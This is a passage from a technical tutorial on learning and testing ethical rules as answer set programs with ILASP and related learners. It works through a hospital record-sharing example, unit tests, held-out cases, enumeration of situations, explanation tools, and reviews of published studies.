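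Hooker and Kim would derive rules from consistency instead. An agent's reasons must make sense even if everyone with the same reasons acts the same way, and its plans must not interfere with the rational plans of others. They see no violation of autonomy in the original medication case, even without the patient's consent. They then change the case so that notifying the overseer would make the patient lose privileges she wants to use, and derive the rule that the system may notify the overseer if the patient has given informed consent to that policy. They grant that people must still identify the reasons for an action and judge what it is rational to believe. A designer could write their rule in an answer set program, so the system would not have to learn it.

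Their criticism of intuition applies equally to learning exceptions, because ILASP, XHAIL and ILED also start from people's verdicts. It is a reason to choose judges carefully, or to derive some rules by argument, but not a reason to prefer exceptions to thresholds. That choice depends more on the kind of considerations in the cases:

| Situation | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A consideration comes in degrees, such as harm or delay | Thresholds | One bound covers every higher degree |
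| A particular fact cancels a rule, such as consent | Exceptions | The rule states the reason for the verdict |
| Important facts are often unknown | Exceptions | `not` and `-` specify what happens when information is missing |
| Both available actions violate some duty | Thresholds | The principle compares the two actions |
| The same feature can count for or against an action | Exceptions | Lower bounds cannot reverse a preference when a score rises |
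| There are few cases, and more of a good feature never makes an action worse | Thresholds | Monotonicity rules out many accidental patterns |
| Degrees matter, but a particular fact can override them | Both, in one answer set program | Numerical comparisons and `not` can appear in the same rule |

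## Testing a learned set of ethical rules

A learner can return a program that fits every judged case and still gives bad verdicts in cases nobody has judged. The hospital has two programs that fit its five cases, the flat one from ILASP and the layered one, and the cases alone cannot show which is better. A designer can test such programs with five checks:

1. Replay every judged case.
2. Try cases that the learner has not seen.
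3. List every situation that the vocabulary allows.
4. Remove facts and see which verdicts change.
5. Read the explanations of the verdicts with an expert in the field.

### Replaying the judged cases

ILASP returns a program that covers every example unless the designer allows penalties. The first check is still useful because the program in use may differ from the one ILASP returned, for example if somebody retyped it or merged it with hand-written rules. Replaying the six COVID cases on the care-robot study's misprinted rule, for instance, would show that it misses both outings that the teacher condemned.

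Amendola, Berei and colleagues (2024), in *Unit Testing in ASP Revisited*, present a language for storing tests inside a program, as comments that an ordinary solver ignores. If the hospital's rules form a block called `policy`, the tests for cases 1 and 2 could look like this:

```
%** @test(name = "case1", scope = { "policy" },
      input = "share.",
      assert = { @trueInAtLeast(number = 1, atoms = "wrong.") }) **%

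%** @test(name = "case2", scope = { "policy" },
      input = "share. consent.",
      assert = { @constraintInAtLeast(number = 1,
                                      constraint = ":- wrong.") }) **%
```

The second test requires at least one answer set without `wrong`. If it required only that no answer set contain `wrong`, a program with no answer sets would incorrectly pass.

Programmers who work this way write the test first, check that the current program fails it, and then change the program and rerun all the tests. Case 4 would have been such a test. Amendola and colleagues suggest that test suites could certify that a program meets ethical requirements. They also show that some tests are very hard to compute in the worst case, so they advise programmers to rely on small inputs, which often suffice to expose an error. Most moral cases are already small, so they suit this approach.

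Dovier and colleagues tested XAI-LAW, their encoding of Italian law, by replaying real criminal cases on it. They looked for rules that were too strict and needed exceptions, and for rules that were too weak, which showed up when the program had an answer set but not the expected one. A failed replay can also indicate a problem in the cases. Dreossi reports that at an earlier stage of the project, with four articles of law and about a hundred precedents, the system exposed inconsistencies among past rulings.

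### Holding cases back

The usual test in machine learning is to learn from some of the cases and predict the rest. With very few cases, a designer can leave out one at a time. Here is the result for the hospital:

| Case left out | Shortest program that fits the other four | Its verdict on the missing case | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `wrong :- not consent, not emergency.` `wrong :- refused.` | wrong | not wrong |
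| 1 | `wrong :- refused.` | not wrong | wrong |
| 2 | `wrong :- share, not emergency.` `wrong :- refused.` | wrong | not wrong |
| 3 | `wrong :- share, not consent.` | wrong | not wrong |
| 4 | `wrong :- share, not consent, not emergency.` | not wrong | wrong |

The score is zero out of five because each case contains information that the other four lack, so ILASP needs all five. The six insulin cases from the care home would score six out of six, because they are two different records, each repeated three times. Neither score is a good guide to how the rules would work in practice.

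A better test uses new cases, preferably from someone who has not seen the rules, and a judge who decides them without knowing the program's verdicts. *Morality is Contextual* (2025) finds 60 demanding cases by selecting dilemmas in which an action breaks exactly one moral rule, such as the rule against deceiving, and the right verdict depends heavily on context. Cases like these test a program's exceptions, which clear-cut violations of its general rules do not.

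### Letting learned rules drive a car

Veronese, Meli and colleagues (2023), in *Inductive Logic Programming For Transparent Alignment With Multiple Moral Values*, tested learned rules in new scenarios on a much larger scale. They started with a simulated car that had learned to drive by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). Its rewards put pedestrians' safety above both passengers' safety and reaching the destination. They used ILASP to explain the car's behaviour.

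From about 36,000 runs they made about 4,000 examples, which described the surroundings and the moves that the car did or did not make. ILASP searched about 300 possible rules in roughly five seconds, whereas training the car had taken about three hours. With the variables renamed, it returned:

```
move_fast(D) :- goal_pos(D,G), G > 1, ped_pos(D,P), P > 2.
move_slow(D) :- goal_pos(D,G), G < 2, ped_pos(D,P), P > 0.
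move_slow(D) :- goal_pos(D,G), G > 2, not ped_pos(D,P), distance(P).
```

`D` is a direction, and `G` and `P` are the distances to the goal and to a pedestrian. These rules covered about 70% of the examples. Veronese and colleagues then used the rules to drive the car in 1,000 random scenarios. No rule applied in some situations, so they manually added a default action of moving slowly.

| Average per run | Original car | Car driven by the rules |
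|---|---|---|
| Steps | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| Collisions with pedestrians | 0.077 | 0.07 |
| Collisions with obstacles | 0 | 0.33 |

The table doesn't support Veronese and colleagues' conclusion that, leaving aside the default action, the rules performed better. The difference in pedestrian collisions is small enough to be chance, and the car now hits an obstacle about once every three runs. Many of these obstacle collisions seem to be due to the default action, but a car that follows these rules needs some default. None of the three rules mentions obstacles, although ILASP could use their positions as features. The explanation therefore leaves out obstacles, which the original car had learned to avoid.

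The third rule is also easy to misread. It can let the car move slowly toward a pedestrian, although it looks as if it applies only when there is no pedestrian in that direction. An ASP rule applies if any value of `P` makes its body true, and when a pedestrian is one cell ahead, `not ped_pos(D,2)` still holds. The first rule has a similar problem when one pedestrian is near and another is three cells away, unless the encoding records only the nearest. A helper predicate such as `ped_near(D)`, with `not ped_near(D)` in the rules, would avoid both errors.

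Even if the learned rules reproduced the car's behaviour perfectly, that would show only that ILASP had explained the car correctly. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) also uses ILASP for explanation, in this case of neural networks, and measures fidelity, which is how closely the rules match the network's preferences. To find out whether rules are ethical, a designer has to compare them with people's verdicts.

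### Listing every situation

The hospital's vocabulary has four yes-or-no facts, which give 16 situations. A solver can list them all with a choice rule, which lets it include or omit each atom in braces. The following program runs both versions of the policy on every situation and keeps only those in which they disagree:

```
{share; consent; emergency; refused}.

wrong_flat :- share, not consent, not emergency.
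wrong_flat :- refused.

wrong_layered :- share, not excused.
excused :- consent.
excused :- emergency, not refused.

differ :- wrong_flat, not wrong_layered.
differ :- wrong_layered, not wrong_flat.
:- not differ.
```

It has six answer sets. Without the last line it has 16, which give this table:

| Other facts | Not refused, both programs | Refused, flat | Refused, layered |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | not wrong (case 0) | **wrong** | **not wrong** |
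| `consent` | not wrong | **wrong** | **not wrong** |
| `emergency` | not wrong | **wrong** | **not wrong** |
| `consent`, `emergency` | not wrong | **wrong** | **not wrong** |
| `share` | wrong (case 1) | wrong | wrong |
| `share`, `consent` | not wrong (case 2) | **wrong** | **not wrong** |
| `share`, `emergency` | not wrong (case 3) | wrong (case 4) | wrong (case 4) |
| `share`, `consent`, `emergency` | not wrong | **wrong** | **not wrong** |

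The programs disagree only when the patient has refused. In four of the six disagreements nobody shares anything, but the flat program still derives `wrong`, because of its clause `wrong :- refused.`

Each of the 11 situations the judge has not decided could receive either verdict, so 2¹¹ = 2,048 patterns of verdicts fit the judged cases.

The medical dilemma that Anderson, Anderson and Armen studied has only 18 combinations, few enough for a person to check them all. Twenty yes-or-no facts give more than a million combinations. With a larger vocabulary, the designer can instead state a requirement and have the solver look for violations. For example, a hospital might require that nobody does wrong unless somebody shares a record. To test this, the designer runs each program with the choice rule and two constraints, `:- not wrong.` and `:- share.` The flat program has four answer sets, all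 of which violate the requirement. The layered program has none, which proves it meets the requirement in every situation the vocabulary can describe.

### Choosing the next case

The disagreements show which cases are worth judging next. The hospital does not need a judge for the four in which nobody shares, since the answer is obvious, but it should choose carefully which one to enter. If it enters `refused` alone as "not wrong", ILASP may replace the bad clause with `wrong :- emergency, refused.`, which fits the cases but still condemns a refusal when nobody has shared anything. Entering `emergency` and `refused` together avoids this and, as before, leads to `wrong :- share, refused.`

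After this repair, the flat program disagrees with the layered one in two situations. In both, an employee shares the record of a patient who has both consented and refused. One of them is also an emergency, and that is the case to put to the judge:

- If the judge says that sharing was wrong, it is presumably wrong without an emergency too. ILASP keeps `wrong :- share, refused.`, which gives both verdicts.
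- If the judge says that sharing was not wrong, ILASP has to lengthen the clause to `wrong :- share, refused, not consent.` The flat program then gives the same verdicts as the layered one in all 16 situations. The emergency may have been decisive, however, so the judge should decide the other situation next.

The judge may well reply that the answer depends on whether the patient consented or refused last, which the vocabulary can't express. If the hospital's files keep only the latest decision, `consent` and `refused` can never both be true, and the constraint `:- consent, refused.` removes both situations from the list. The repaired flat program and the layered program then agree on every remaining situation, and the hospital can choose whichever its staff find easier to read.

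### Removing facts

Real records are often incomplete. For the fourth check, the designer deletes one fact at a time from a judged case and runs the program again. Both of the hospital's programs give these results:

| Case | Fact removed | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | `consent` | not wrong | wrong |
| 3 | `emergency` | not wrong | wrong |
| 4 | `refused` | wrong | not wrong |

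An employee who loses the consent form is therefore in the wrong, but one who never looks for a refusal in an emergency is not, which gives staff a reason not to look. The hospital could write `-refused` in the emergency exception to require an explicit record that the patient has not refused, but then nobody could share the record of an unconscious patient who had never been asked. A duty to check the file first would be better, though it needs a new predicate.

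To test every case of missing information, the designer can let each of the four facts be true, explicitly false or unknown, which gives 3⁴ = 81 records instead of 16.

Dovier and colleagues also ran their program with only some of the facts of a case, because this can reveal missing exceptions. For vague facts they used choice rules, which let the program consider several possibilities. Under Italian law, for example, the difference between robbery and snatch theft can depend on how tightly an object was attached to the victim's body. If the tightness is unknown, the program produces an answer set for each level. A photograph that shows a gap between the victim's handbag and waist can then rule out some of these answer sets. Dovier and colleagues suggest that a judge could accept a conclusion that holds in every answer set, and investigate further if it holds in only a few. A hospital could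 treat an uncertain emergency the same way instead of assuming there was none.

### Reading explanations with an expert

In the last check, an expert in the field reads the reasons behind individual verdicts. *An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) compares the tools that produce such explanations, and their differences matter for rules with exceptions. In case 1, the employee shared a record without consent or an emergency. The tool xclingo connects a conclusion only to the positive conditions of its rule, so it would cite the sharing and omit the lack of consent. A programmer can correct this by attaching a message to the rule. xASP2 also shows the atoms it assumes to be false, and s(CASP) prints lines that begin "there is no evidence that". Such a line could show an employee who did have consent what to dispute.

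xclingo also cannot explain why a person's action was not classified as wrong, because it explains only atoms that are in the answer set, and `wrong` is absent. To get an explanation, the hospital would have to add a rule that derives an atom such as `permitted`.

*Automated legal reasoning with discretion to act using s(LAW)* (2024) uses s(CASP) with sentence templates so experts who don't program can follow the reasoning. Dovier and colleagues tested two other tools, xclingo2 and xASP, on 30 cases. On average, xclingo2 took 0.078 seconds to produce a text explanation, and xASP took 1.65 seconds to draw a graph. Both are fast enough for a courtroom, but these times do not measure whether a judge would understand the result.

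A clear explanation can also give the wrong reason. When Hal refuses to take Dave's insulin, the explanation is that there is no evidence that Dave is not diabetic. Diabetes appears in it because the mode declarations allowed no other condition. Many people would say that Hal should not take the insulin because it belongs to Dave, but ownership cannot appear in an explanation if the vocabulary does not include it. A program that had learned `wrong :- monday.` from case 4 would explain its verdict by the day of the week, even though each step would follow correctly from the rules.

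An expert can test a stated reason by changing only that fact. Would it be all right for Hal to take the insulin without asking if he knew that Dave was not diabetic? If the expert says no, the vocabulary needs a predicate for permission. Some tools can help by producing contrastive explanations, which explain why one outcome occurred instead of another. The method Eiter and colleagues describe changes the program as little as possible until the other outcome appears, and may add facts from a list that the user supplies. For case 1, the result could be that consent or an emergency would have excused the employee. The result will not include an excuse that is missing from the list.

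Eiter and colleagues say that making explanations concise and understandable to non-experts is still an open problem. They cite 2026 work by Saribatur and colleagues in which grouping details helped people understand explanations and omitting details reduced mental effort. For ethical rules, a shorter explanation is risky if it doesn't mention that consent was missing.

The expert should also review the rules as a whole, because an explanation of one verdict cannot show that a rule is missing. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes how researchers asked experts whether a care robot's rules were understandable and correct, and whether any were missing. One expert contributed to a new rule for when a user complains during exercise. People wrote these rules, but the same questions would suit learned ones. The experts were academics in fields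 such as logic and software engineering, so a hospital should also ask nurses and patients, who are more likely to know which situations the rules don't cover.

### Which tests the ethics studies ran

The ethics demonstrations that used XHAIL and ILED did little to test the learned rules beyond the cases they were learned from. In the care-robot study, Dyoub and colleagues used XHAIL on two sets of six cases and discussed one new situation, Sara's trip to the gym, which the learned rule could not settle without a further rule about time. They did not hold back cases for testing, list all the situations or test the rules with users, and they left collecting scenarios for evaluation to future work. The 2020 chatbot study with ILED reported no test on new replies, and the 2019 study with XHAIL measured run times, which show only how fast the learner is.

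In *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts*, Wang, Li and Bao (2024) built on ILED to make a learner that can handle contradictory verdicts. Their ethical test used a single message, in which a teenager tells a chatbot that they are sad and want to die. Some people had advised the chatbot to restrain the teenager, and others to encourage them. The learner scores each rule by the number of examples that support it minus the number that conflict with it, and it kept the rule to restrain. Wang and colleagues count this as a success because the rule agrees with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. But the score depends on how many people gave each answer, so the same method would have kept the malicious advice if most of them had given it.

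The learner was tested on unseen data describing people's movements in surveillance videos. After training on 90% of 1,000 examples, it had an F1 score of 0.933 on the remaining 10% when 0.1% of the examples had altered labels, and 0.664 when 1% did. These results are useful evidence of how well the learner tolerates errors, but they do not show that it can find moral exceptions.

XAI-LAW used more cases than the ethics demonstrations. Dovier and colleagues gave ILASP about 22 past judgments for most sets of articles and 70 for the largest. Learning took between 0.2 and 550 seconds. They do not report how accurately the learned rules predict judgments that ILASP had not seen. This matters because some rules rest on very little. From one judgment about a slap, for example, ILASP learned that anyone who slaps another person causes damage:

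```
damage(R, V) :- R != V, agent(R), agent(V), slap(R, V).
```

The rule is easy to read and has no exceptions. A later judgment about a harmless slap could contradict it, and testing the rule on held-out judgments might have revealed this.

GenEth had the strongest test of the ethics systems because its Ethical Turing Test compared the system with outside ethicists and included some new cases. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) had a more systematic design, using data in which participants chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. The researchers trained a separate model for each participant on 70% of that person's choices, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. They also created five simulated decision-makers with known rules, based on how people had described their own reasoning. The models were highly accurate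 on unseen choices, but they were not answer set programs.

The hospital could use the same design with ILASP. It could write a policy with known exceptions, generate verdicts from it, and count how many cases ILASP needs to recover every exception. It could then repeat the experiment with real judges, whose exceptions nobody knows in advance.
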